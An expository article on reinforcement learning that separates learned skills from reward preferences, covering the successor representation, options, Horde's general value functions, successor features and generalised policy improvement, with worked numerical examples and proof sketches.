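# Representing learned skills separately from reward-based preferences in reinforcement learning

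## What is lost when the reward changes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Usually a designer picks one reward at the outset, and the agent learns everything for the sake of that reward. If the designer later wants something different, much of that learning is wasted, even though the world the agent acts in hasn't changed. Since the early 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to avoid this, mostly by storing what the agent can do separately from a description of what it should aim for.

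### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as its location on a map. In each state the agent takes an action, and the dynamics, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The Markov assumption is that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and a policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action to take in each state.

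The agent's aim is a large total of reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, does the shrinking: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step from now counts as 8.1. The value function $Q$ is the expected discounted total after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

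Once an agent has $Q$ for some policy, it can get a policy at least as good by taking the action with the highest $Q$ in every state. It can also learn $Q$ without knowing the dynamics. Q-learning, the textbook algorithm for this, keeps a running estimate for each state-action pair. After each step, it adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the best next action. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum, without recording what the reward was for.

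### A commute under two sets of wants

Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, show why that matters with a commute to the office. The commuter always stops for coffee on the way. One route has length 4 and passes a cafe with 3-star coffee and 5-star food. On a day when the commuter has had breakfast and is running late, distance matters half as much again as coffee, and food does not matter at all. With weights of -1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, the route is worth

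$$(-1.5 \times 4) + (1 \times 3) + (0 \times 5) = -3$$

The next day the commuter is hungry, and food matters as much as coffee:

$$(-1.5 \times 4) + (1 \times 3) + (1 \times 5) = 2$$

The streets and the cafe have not changed. An agent that kept the three numbers 4, 3 and 5 can update the route's value from -3 to 2 with one line of arithmetic, but an agent that kept only the -3 cannot. Another route of the same length, with the same coffee but 1-star food, is also worth -3 on the first day but -2 on the second. The stored total is the same for both routes because the first day's weights multiplied the food rating by zero. An agent that kept only this total would have to go back and find out about the food. It could instead learn the best route for every possible set of weights in advance, but there are infinitely many sets.

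The quantities in the example (distance, coffee, food) are reward features, written $\phi$, and the weights form a preference vector, written $w$. The reward for a step is the weighted sum $r = \phi \cdot w$. The commute has no discounting or randomness, so a route and a policy are the same thing. In general, the agent predicts the expected discounted total of each feature under each policy. These predictions are called successor features, and their sum, weighted by $w$, is the policy's value.

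A skill is a learned policy, or one member of a learned family of policies, that the agent keeps for use under other rewards. The route past the cafe is a skill in this sense, even on days when it is a poor choice.

Here, "preference" means only the weights in a reward, which need not reflect anything a person wants or has said. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) suggest that the weights $w$ could represent the changing tastes of an animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry, or the market prices facing a producer whose production line stays much the same. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the choice of route. Doubling all three would double every route's value without changing their order.

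The same paper defines a family of tasks by fixing the features and letting only $w$ vary, which restricts the family to rewards that are weighted sums of those features. The paper points out that this form can represent any single reward, since one of the features could be the reward itself, but that feature does not help when the reward changes.

### What an agent can store

Agents differ in what they keep from their experience, and a change of reward treats the possible stores very differently.

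| What the agent stored | What survives a new reward | What the agent must compute or learn again |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | The behaviour itself | How good the behaviour now is, and whether a better one exists |
| A value function $Q$ | The old ranking of actions, which amounts to a policy | The values, from new experience |
| A model of the dynamics | The whole model | The new reward function, then a fresh round of planning |
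| Predictions of features under known policies | The predictions, for those policies | The new weights, then one weighted sum per action and policy; more learning if no known policy suits |

Value functions adapt poorly to a changed reward because of how agents learn them. In its simplest form, Q-learning passes the effect of a change back one step at a time. If a reward changes at the end of a long route, the agent has to travel there before any estimate changes, and then only the estimate for the last step does. Each further trip updates the estimate one step earlier, until the change reaches the start of the route. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, argue that the gap between this and planning with a model is categorical and unrelated to learning speed. An agent with a model needs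 to learn about the new reward only at the spot where it occurs, and can then choose correctly from a distant starting point on the first attempt. An agent with stored values generally has to travel from that starting point to the changed reward before it can do the same.

A model of the environment gives the most freedom to change the reward, but planning with it takes a lot of computation at decision time. Each sweep of value iteration, a standard planning method, takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With four actions and a thousand states, that is about four million operations, and planning takes many sweeps. An accurate model of a complicated environment is also hard to learn.

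Feature predictions fall between the two. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes this trade-off as caching: the agent works out the answers to certain questions about the future ahead of time, so it can look them up later with little computation, but it gives up the ability to answer other questions. For example, it may have a stored answer to "How much coffee will I get if I follow this route?", but it has one for "What would happen if I turned left here and then wandered about?" only if a policy that does so was stored.

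Each prediction is specific to a particular policy. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) models an animal that learns a separate value function for each type of reward, such as food or water, and adds them up, weighted by its current hunger and thirst. In the paper's demonstration, an agent moves at random over a 6 × 6 grid with three items and learns one value function per item. It can then compute the value of any combination of the items, such as one with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The weighted sum is correct because all three value functions are for the same random policy.

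The paper also claims that an animal whose needs change immediately gets the *optimal* value function for its new needs, which does not follow. Suppose an animal can open only one of two doors, with one unit of food behind the first and one unit of water behind the second. If it wants only food, the most it can get is 1, and the same is true if it wants only water. If it wants both equally, the most it can get is still 1, but adding the two optimal values gives 2. Re-weighting gives the value of the old behaviour under the new needs, and finding the best new behaviour takes a further step. Carvalho and colleagues make a milder version of this point in a footnote, calling the re-weighted values "a good first guess".

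### Reasons for the separation, and its price

The simplest reason to keep skills separate from preferences is that agents need a lot of experience to learn. Barreto and colleagues note in the DeepMind article that an agent typically needs several weeks' worth of uninterrupted play to learn a single Atari game, while people in some cases reach the same level in fifteen minutes. Much of what the agent learns in those weeks is how the game responds to the controls, which would be just as useful under a different scoring rule.

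Preferences can also change faster than an agent can be retrained. Millidge and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned that one lever delivered sugary juice and another delivered extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then induced a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, and the rats immediately went to the salt lever. If they had stored only a total value for each lever, they should have avoided the salt until they happened to taste some and found it good. The rats had therefore stored something about what each lever led to, separately from how pleasant or unpleasant it had been.

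A separate preference vector also makes the goal explicit. In a table of $Q$ values, the goal is spread over every entry and mixed with the dynamics and the discounting. A preference vector is a short list that a person can read. For example, if the weights for distance, coffee and food are (-1.5, 1, 0), the agent gives no weight to food. This benefit is easy to overrate, because the vector shows how the agent scores outcomes but doesn't directly show what it will do. The entries may also have no labels if a neural network learned the features.

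Separating skills from preferences gives the agent more to learn. With three routes out of the house and three features, the commuter's agent stores nine numbers at the front door, where a plain value function stores three. It also needs the features themselves and the weights. The weights are usually easier to obtain than the features. If somebody states them, the agent doesn't have to learn them, and if it sees only rewards, it can fit them by ordinary regression. In the noise-free commute, three sufficiently different routes would be enough to determine all three weights. In most work, researchers have designed the features by hand, and Carvalho and colleagues list discovering useful ones as a central challenge.

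Choosing features means guessing which rewards will come later. The agent in the commuting example could respond to hunger only because it had kept the food ratings when food carried no weight. If the commuter had wanted a quiet table instead, no choice of weights would have helped, because nobody had recorded the noise. Weighted sums also rule out some ordinary preferences. One weight for each cannot represent a commuter who wants either good coffee or good food but gains nothing extra from having both. Someone could add a feature for "at least one of the two", but would have to think of it before learning starts. A longer list of features covers more of the rewards that might come, but it slows learning.

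### Fixed dynamics and the measurement of transfer

All of this assumes that the dynamics stay the same while the reward changes. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* adopted this assumption in 2016, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still describes the framework as one where tasks share their dynamics and differ only in rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a road closes, an agent with a model can delete one link and plan again, but an agent with feature predictions must relearn them for every route that used the road, at every junction leading up to it. Some changes in the world can still be expressed as changes in the reward weights. Barreto and colleagues remark that a weight can represent a feature's availability as well as its desirability, so a weight of zero on food could represent a general food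 shortage, but not a shortage at a single cafe.

Transfer is what the agent gains on a new task from its work on earlier ones. The 2016 paper defines it strictly, requiring that an agent trained on a larger set of tasks always do at least as well on any given task as it would have after training on only part of that set. Barreto and colleagues measure transfer by evaluating the policy the agent follows once it has the new preference vector but before it has improved that policy on the new task. This performance before further learning shows how useful the stored skills are by themselves. Performance after further learning is separate and covers both how quickly the agent improves and how well it eventually performs.

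The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. In a small grid world from the DeepMind article, an agent learned one skill for seeking coffee and another for seeking food, and was then given the new task of seeking coffee while avoiding food. It scored well immediately by combining the two skills. A Q-learning agent that started from scratch scored very poorly at first but eventually overtook it. Barreto and colleagues reply that the agent can use the combined policy as a starting point for further learning. Some experiments report a single figure that mixes the two measures. One experiment in the 2016 paper reports the total reward an agent collects over 250 tasks in a row, with 20,000 steps on each, so a method that starts well and a method that learns fast can get the same score.

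## First separations: predicted futures and reusable actions, 1993 to 2014

The oldest form of feature prediction is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It has one feature for each state, equal to 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. The agent learns how much time it will spend in each state, and separately learns how much reward each state gives.

*The Successor Representation and Temporal Context* (Gershman, Moore and colleagues) describes Dayan's aim as generalisation between states with similar successors. For example, two doors that open onto the same corridor should have about the same value, even if they look nothing alike and whatever the corridor contains.

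### The successor representation

The representation is a table $M$ with a row and a column for every state. The entry $M(s, s')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ when the agent starts in $s$ and follows a fixed policy $\pi$. A visit after $k$ steps counts as $\gamma^k$, so being in $s'$ at the start counts as 1.

Let $P$ be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under $\pi$. The entries of $P^t$ are then the probabilities of being in each state after $t$ steps, and adding these up with discounting gives

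$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \gamma^3 P^3 + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by $\gamma P$ gives the same series without its first term, so $\gamma P M = M - I$. Rearranging gives $(I - \gamma P)M = I$, or

$$M = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$$

Now let $r$ be a list of the rewards for being in each state. The expected reward $t$ steps from now is $P^t r$, so the value of each state under $\pi$ is

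$$V = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots = Mr$$

The dynamics, the policy and the discounting are all in $M$, and the reward is all in $r$.

A chain of three states is enough to show this at work. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 leads back to itself forever. With $\gamma = 0.5$,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

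The first row describes the future from state 1. The agent is in state 1 now, which counts as 1. It is in state 2 after one step, which counts as 0.5. From the second step on it is in state 3, which counts as 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 0.5. Every row adds up to 2, because the agent is in exactly one state at each step and $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$.

If only state 3 gives a reward, of 1 per step, then $r = (0, 0, 1)$ and the values of the three states are $(0.5, 1, 2)$. If the reward in state 3 drops to 0 and the reward in state 2 rises to 4, then $r = (0, 4, 0)$ and the values become $(2, 4, 0)$. The agent has to learn the new rewards in states 2 and 3, but $M$ does not change, so the agent can compute the correct new value of state 1 without going through the chain again.

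Some authors start counting one step later. Carvalho and colleagues leave out the present state, which would make the first row of this table $(0, 1, 1)$. The two versions contain the same information, but anyone comparing formulas between papers has to check which one each paper uses.

### Learning the table

An agent that doesn't know $P$ can learn $M$ from experience, in much the same way as it would learn values. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, it updates the whole row for $s$, making this change for every state $j$:

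$$M(s,j) \leftarrow M(s,j) + \alpha\left[\mathbb{1}(s = j) + \gamma M(s',j) - M(s,j)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{1}(s = j)$ is 1 if $s$ and $j$ are the same state and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is the difference between the old prediction and a better-informed one, which adds $\mathbb{1}(s = j)$ for the state the agent just left to the discounted prediction from the state it has reached.

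Suppose the table for the chain starts with all zeros, $\alpha$ is 1, and the agent repeatedly travels from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, then once round state 3's loop. The row for state 1 is $(1, 0, 0)$ after the first trip, $(1, 0.5, 0)$ after the second, $(1, 0.5, 0.25)$ after the third and $(1, 0.5, 0.375)$ after the fourth, and it continues towards $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$. Information about state 3 moves back one step per trip, as it does in Q-learning. Unlike Q-learning, the update rule doesn't include reward, so the agent has to learn the table only once for a given policy, however often the reward changes afterwards.

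However, $M$ is a large table. With a thousand states, there are only a thousand values to store, but $M$ has a million entries. Carvalho and colleagues note that keeping a prediction about every state becomes impractical in large state spaces. This is one reason later work moved to successor features, which predict a short list of measured quantities instead.

### One table, one policy

Like every feature prediction, $M$ is tied to one policy, which is a more serious limitation than its size. Carvalho and colleagues write that $M$ discards information about individual transitions. An exact table does let us recover $P = (I - M^{-1})/\gamma$, but $P$ averages over the policy's choices, so it contains no information about actions that the policy never takes.

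Adding a side branch to the chain shows the drawback. The agent can now also move from state 1 to state 4, and from there either return to state 1 or go on to state 5, where it stays. Under the stored policy, the agent always moves from state 1 to state 2, and from state 4 back to state 1. It has a complete table for this policy and knows where each action leads. The rewards then change, so that state 3 gives 1 per step and state 5 gives 10.

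The old table correctly gives state 1 a value of 0.5 under the old policy, and state 4 a value of 0.25, since an agent that turns back in state 4 never reaches state 5. In state 1, the agent compares its two exits. Going to state 2 looks worth 0.5 and going to state 4 looks worth 0.125, so it goes to state 2. But if it went to state 4 and then on to state 5, it would get 5.

Acting on the new values sometimes helps. An agent that started in state 4 would immediately identify state 5 as the better exit. An agent that starts in state 1 gets the same benefit only after it adopts the new choice in state 4, relearns $M$ for the changed policy, and compares the exits again. This example takes one round of relearning, but an environment with more forks could take many.

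Psychologists have since used this gap, between judging the old policy and finding the best one, to test whether people store something like $M$.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, stored pieces of behaviour for reuse. They called each piece an option, and it has three parts:

- a start set, the states in which the agent may begin the option;
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
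- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that the option ends on arrival in each state.

One of their examples is an option for opening a door. The agent can start it only where there is a door, follows a policy of reaching for the knob and turning it, and stops when the door is open. An ordinary action also fits the definition, as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose between "turn left" and "open the door" just as it would between two ordinary actions.

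The higher-level learner keeps an estimate $Q(s, o)$ of the value of starting option $o$ in state $s$. When an option has run for $k$ steps and stopped in state $s'$, the learner updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

where $r$ is the discounted reward collected along the way. This is Q-learning with longer strides. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an option that takes three steps without reward and ends where the best next option is worth 1 has a target value of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The learner makes one decision where an ordinary Q-learner would make three.

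To test the idea, Sutton and colleagues built a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could move up, down, left or right, but a third of the time it slipped in one of the other three directions. They gave it eight options, two for each room, which took it from anywhere in the room to one of the room's two hallways. In the first task, the goal was in a hallway. Planning with single actions spread correct values outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep, while planning with the hallway options produced accurate values for all the rooms after two sweeps.

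The second task put the goal in the middle of a room and kept the same eight options. No hallway option stops in the middle of a room, so the agent also needed the single actions. With both, its values were close to correct everywhere by the fourth sweep. In a separate comparison of agents that learned by trial and error without a model, those with options reached either goal much sooner, even on their first attempt. But in the second task, the agent with only hallway options did worst in the long run, running from hallway to hallway and sometimes reaching the goal by chance.

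These experiments show that an option's route to the hallway works as well under a new reward as it did before, so the agent doesn't have to relearn it. The higher-level learner does have to relearn the values $Q(s, o)$ from scratch, because they measure how good each option was for reaching the old goal. The option's start set, policy and stopping rule don't help the learner estimate the new values.

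An agent that plans with options also needs a model of each option, and half of that model stays valid when the rewards change. That half predicts where the option will end and how long it will take, which depends only on the dynamics. The other half is a single number for the expected reward along the way, which is wrong once the rewards on the route change. If the agent had kept a separate total for each reward feature, it could have re-weighted those totals to match the new rewards.

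Running an option until it stops can also be wasteful. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent with the values $Q(s, o)$ can compare, at every step, continuing its current option with starting another, and that switching whenever another option is worth more never reduces the total reward. In one test, an agent crossed an open space using seven options that each led straight to a landmark. It took 600 steps when it ran every option to the end and 474 when it could switch early and cut the corners. The best possible route took 425. The agent still ran only one option at a time, whereas later methods such as the Option Keyboard can blend stored skills.

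Sutton and colleagues let an agent learn the hallway routes by itself. They gave each option its own subgoal, worth 1 for reaching its hallway and 0 for leaving the room any other way, while the real task gave no reward. The agent moved at random and learned all eight options. So skills can be learned from rewards unrelated to any task, but a person still had to choose the subgoals, and Sutton and colleagues left open where good ones would come from. They also warned that adding options indiscriminately can slow planning.

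### Horde and general value functions

The agent in that last experiment learned about each of eight policies while following none of them. Researchers call this off-policy learning, and it makes it practical to learn many skills or predictions from one stream of experience. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot control system built around it. The system is made up of many small learners, called demons, each of which learns the answer to one question about the future.

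Each question takes the form of a general value function, which is an ordinary value function with every part open to choice. To pose one, a designer specifies four things: a policy $\pi$ to ask about, a quantity $r$ to add up at each step, a final amount $z$ to add at the end, and a function $\gamma(s)$ that gives the probability of continuing on arrival in state $s$. If the question ends at time $T$, the answer is

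$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,z) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(S_k) + z(S_T) \,\Big|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

None of the four has to relate to the agent's actual task. In a board game, setting $r = 1$ and $z = 0$ gives a prediction of how many more moves the game will last, whoever wins. Ordinary discounting is the special case in which the probability of continuing is the same everywhere.

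The successor representation also fits this scheme. Each state $j$ defines one question, in which $r$ is 1 in $j$ and 0 elsewhere, the probability of continuing is constant, and nothing is added at the end. The answers under one policy make up the table $M$, in the version that starts counting at the next step.

Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby obstacles. One demon predicted how many time steps the robot would take to reach a wall if it kept driving forward. Another predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. The experimenters moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held its wheels in the air, and then to a wooden floor. Each move changed the dynamics, so the second demon had to relearn its prediction, which became accurate again each time.

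In another experiment, eight demons each learned to maximise the reading of a different sensor while the robot spun at random. After 100,000 time steps, a little under three hours, all eight had near-optimal policies. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight one after another would have taken about 200,000. The paper suggests that thousands or even millions more could have learned in parallel from the same data. That is plausible for this robot because random spinning soon brings it into every position it can reach. Random behaviour would be much less useful for learning a skill that starts somewhere the robot rarely goes.

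If the robot's owner wants a high reading on one of the eight sensors, Horde already has a policy for it, but it has none for a mixture of light and warmth. Adding the demons' values together would overestimate what the robot can get, as it did for the animal with two doors, and Horde has no preference vector or other rule for combining what the demons learn. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that they make "only suggestive comments" about how an agent would use this knowledge.

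### Storing policies with their feature totals

By then, Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues (2008) had already combined stored policies with preference weights in *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They studied families of tasks that differ only in the preference vector. For each policy it keeps, their agent also stores the long-run average amount of each feature that the policy collects per unit of time. These averages are undiscounted, but they serve the same purpose as discounted totals.

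Given a new preference vector, the agent multiplies each stored policy's feature averages by the new weights, adds the products, and starts from the policy with the highest sum. Suppose one policy yields 10 loads of gold and 2 of wood per hundred steps, and another yields 3 of gold and 9 of wood. With weights of 0.8 for gold and 0.2 for wood, the first scores 8.4 and the second 4.2, so the agent starts from the first. It then keeps learning under the new weights and stores the resulting policy only if it beats the starting policy by more than a set margin. If one policy is best for a range of weights, the agent needs to store it only once.

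A shorter paper by Mehta and colleagues, under the same title, tests this in a simple strategy game in which a peasant gathers gold and wood and fights off enemies. It compares two learners. The flat one has a single value function for the whole game. The other divides the game into a hierarchy of subtasks, such as harvesting, depositing and walking to a given place, and stores feature totals for each subtask. Both were trained on up to ten random sets of weights and then tested on a new set.

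After training on one set of weights, the hierarchical learner mastered the new task very quickly. Walking to the gold mine is the same whatever gold is worth, so the learner could reuse that subtask unchanged. The flat learner started from a policy suited to the old weights and learned more slowly than it would have from scratch, an effect called negative transfer. It improved as it trained on more sets of weights, and the 2008 article reports significant transfer for both kinds of learner.

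An agent that chooses a stored policy once, at the start, by its average performance over the whole task risks negative transfer. Even the best stored policy may be bad for the new weights, and the agent will use it anyway. The agent also can't follow one stored policy in the forest and another at the mine unless a designer has already divided the game that way. Later work on successor features let the agent choose again at every step.

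### Planning with a learned model

Mehta and colleagues' agents carried over a model of the dynamics as well as their policies. The agents learned this model by counting how often each subtask led to each outcome, and it remained valid when the weights changed. To find out how much of the benefit came from the model, the researchers repeated the experiment without storing any policies. Both the hierarchical and the flat learner still gained from keeping the model. Storing policies as well helped the hierarchical learner further, but left the flat learner slightly worse off than with the model alone.

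This experiment was small and used only one game, but researchers have compared stored predictions with models ever since. An agent with a model can plan even for rewards that aren't weighted sums of features chosen in advance. With a good model, it could also handle the side branch in the chain. Value iteration starts from the new rewards, and each sweep carries them back by one state. State 4 has a higher value than state 2 after the second sweep, and by the third sweep the plan from state 1 goes to state 4. The agent finds this plan without taking a step in the world and without a stored policy that had ever visited state 5.

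Value iteration updates every state in each full sweep, which takes too much computation in a large environment. Tree search simulates only futures that start from the agent's present state, and has been very effective in Go and chess, where the rules supply a perfect model. A learned model makes mistakes that accumulate over a long simulation. If each simulated step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a run of 20 steps has only about a 36% chance of containing no error. Stored predictions have errors too, but the agent doesn't have to simulate 20 steps every time it makes a decision.

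In practice the two approaches overlap. The hallway options sped up planning because the planner could treat crossing a room as a single step, and the Horde paper proposes using its predictions to model such moves. A planner with good options needs fewer steps to look equally far ahead, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

In their 2024 review, Carvalho and colleagues judged that planning with learned models had achieved only limited success beyond problems like Go and chess, and that scalable methods for video games were still at an early stage. They argue for stored predictions in the review, and their judgment isn't based on a direct comparison of the two approaches.

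*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) provides firmer evidence on whether stored predictions could be as flexible as a model. Brantley and colleagues tried to remove the restriction to a fixed list of policies by computing the feature totals of every possible policy at once. From the finished set, an agent can efficiently read off the best policy for any new feature weights. In a grid of nine cells with two features, the set for one corner cell had just five extreme points, each belonging to a policy that is best under some choice of weights. But building the set requires an accurate model, and the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With four actions and a thousand states, there are $4^{1000}$ deterministic policies alone. Brantley and colleagues say that their implementation does not scale to large, unknown environments. An agent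 in such an environment has to rely on a short list of policies and needs a way to use them that does better than any one of them alone.

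## Successor features and choosing among stored policies, 2016 to 2026

An agent that can switch between stored policies can earn more reward than it would by following the best one alone. Barreto and colleagues developed a way to do this in 2016. Their agent stores successor features for each policy and uses them to compute what that policy would earn under a new reward. At each step, it takes the action with the highest predicted value under any stored policy. Mehta and colleagues' earlier agent chose a policy only once, at the start of a task.

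### From features to values

The method assumes that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of features, $r = \phi \cdot w$. Putting this into the definition of the value function gives

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\phi_{t+1} \cdot w + \gamma\, \phi_{t+2} \cdot w + \dots\right] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\, \phi_{t+2} + \dots\right] \cdot w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

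where the expectations start from action $a$ in state $s$. The weights can move outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. Nothing in the derivation is approximate, so exact successor features and exact weights give exact values.

The vector $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ has one entry for each feature. With a thousand states, four actions and three features, the vectors for all state-action pairs have 12,000 entries in total, compared with a million in the successor representation's table.

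The agent can learn $\psi$ because it satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the prediction at one step to the prediction at the next:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \psi^{\pi}(s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

This is the usual equation for values with $\phi$ in place of the reward, so any method that learns values can learn $\psi$ by treating each feature as a reward.

The agent fits the weights separately. At each step it sees the features and the reward, and it nudges $w$ to shrink the gap between $\phi \cdot w$ and $r$:

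$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left[r - \phi \cdot w\right]\phi$$

Suppose the weights for coffee and food start at $(0, 0)$, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a step with one unit of coffee and no food brings a reward of 5. The weights become $(2.5, 0)$. This update changes the value of every state from which a stored policy would reach coffee, however far away, whereas Q-learning would have changed a single entry. But the agent learns nothing about food until it comes across some.

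### A choice between coffee and food

When new weights arrive, the agent multiplies them by every stored $\psi$ to get the value of each policy under the new reward. This step goes by the name of generalised policy evaluation in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019). Generalised policy improvement, or GPI, then picks the action:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a} \max_{i}\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

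Here is a small problem, without discounting, in which GPI gains something and also misses something. The agent starts in S and has three exits:

- Up gives 20 coffee, then a choice between 10 more coffee and 30 food.
- Down gives 20 food, then another 20 food.
- Middle gives nothing, then a choice between 29 coffee, 39 food, and a mixed bundle with 28 of each.

The agent has stored two policies. One maximizes only coffee, so it goes Up and takes the extra coffee. The other maximizes only food, so it goes Down and collects food. Under the new weights $(1, 1)$, which make coffee and food equally valuable, the coffee-only policy earns 30 and the food-only policy earns 40.

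| First action | Coffee-only policy afterwards (coffee, food) | Food-only policy afterwards (coffee, food) | Best value under (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | (30, 0) | (20, 30) | 50 |
| Down | (0, 40) | (0, 40) | 40 |
| Middle | (29, 0) | (0, 39) | 39 |

GPI chooses Up. At the next fork it compares again and takes the 30 food, so it earns 50, more than either stored policy.

The agent benefits from predicting what a policy would do in places it doesn't normally go. The food-only policy never goes Up, but from there it would take the 30 food, and the agent has stored that prediction. The agent doesn't need the coffee-only policy here, since improving on the food-only policy alone also leads Up. A library of policies is more useful on a longer route, where different policies give the best prediction at different points.

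The best route goes to Middle and then takes the mixed bundle, which is worth 56. GPI misses it because neither stored policy would take that bundle. At Middle, the coffee-only policy would take 29 coffee and the food-only policy 39 food, so GPI values Middle at no more than 39. An agent that started at the Middle fork would compare the three bundles directly and choose the mixed one, but an agent starting from S has no reason to go there.

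One more round of learning fixes this. The agent's new policy takes the mixed bundle at the Middle fork, even though it never goes there from S. After the agent learns successor features for this policy, the entry for Middle is $(28, 28)$, so in the next comparison at S, Middle scores 56 and Up scores 50.

### Two guarantees

Barreto and colleagues prove that GPI is never worse than any of the policies it draws on, apart from an allowance for errors. Suppose the agent's estimate of each stored policy's value is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state and for every action. Then the GPI policy $\pi$ satisfies

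$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

To see why, first take $\varepsilon = 0$, and let $Q_{\max}$ be the highest value that any stored policy has for a given state and action. Suppose the agent takes an action and then hands control to whichever stored policy has the best value at that point. If it instead uses GPI for one step before the handover, its value can't fall, because GPI picks the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$, which is at least as good as what any stored policy would have done there. The same argument applies to each further step of delay. In the limit the agent always follows GPI, and its value is still at least $Q_{\max}$.

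When the value estimates have errors of up to $\varepsilon$, each step of delay can reduce the value by up to $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. The discounted sum of these losses is at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Comparing the result with the true values instead of the estimates adds up to another $\varepsilon$, for a total of at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The same bound applies to ordinary policy improvement, which uses one stored policy.

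The other theorem compares GPI with the best possible policy. It applies when each stored policy is optimal for some weights $w_j$. Let $\phi_{\max}$ be the greatest length that the feature vector can have. Let $d$ be the distance from the new weights $w$ to the nearest $w_j$. Then the value of the GPI policy falls short of the optimal value by at most

$$\frac{2\,(d\,\phi_{\max} + \varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

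The proof starts from the stored policy whose weights are nearest to the new ones. On any step, the rewards in the old and new tasks differ by at most $\delta = d\,\phi_{\max}$. Discounting limits the total difference over all future steps to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The best achievable value and the stored policy's value can each shift by at most that much between the two tasks. In the worst case they shift in opposite directions, and the stored policy falls $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ short of the optimum. GPI does at least as well as that policy, apart from the allowance for errors.

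This argument uses only the nearest stored policy, so the bound does not reflect any benefit from combining several. With exact values, an agent that followed only the policy with the nearest weights would have the same guarantee. Experiments are needed to find out whether combining policies helps.

### Four rooms and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues' main test was a continuous version of the four-room world. It contained twelve objects in three classes, and each class carried a reward between -1 and 1. The agent had to pick up the good objects, avoid the bad ones and reach a goal in the farthest room. Reaching the goal always gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Every 20,000 steps, the three classes received new random rewards, which created a new task, for a total of 250 tasks.

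They compared their agent with Q-learning and with probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier method in which an agent sometimes follows one of its old policies and favours those that have scored well. Policy reuse collected roughly twice as much reward as Q-learning, and the agent with successor features and GPI collected more than twice as much as policy reuse.

The experiment helped this agent by signalling when the task had changed and by setting no limit on how many policies it could store. By the end, it was comparing nearly 250 policies at every step. For agents with less memory, Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those already in the library. GPI picks the highest of many predictions, which is often an overestimate. To guard against this, the agent kept updating the successor features of whichever stored policy had the highest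 prediction.

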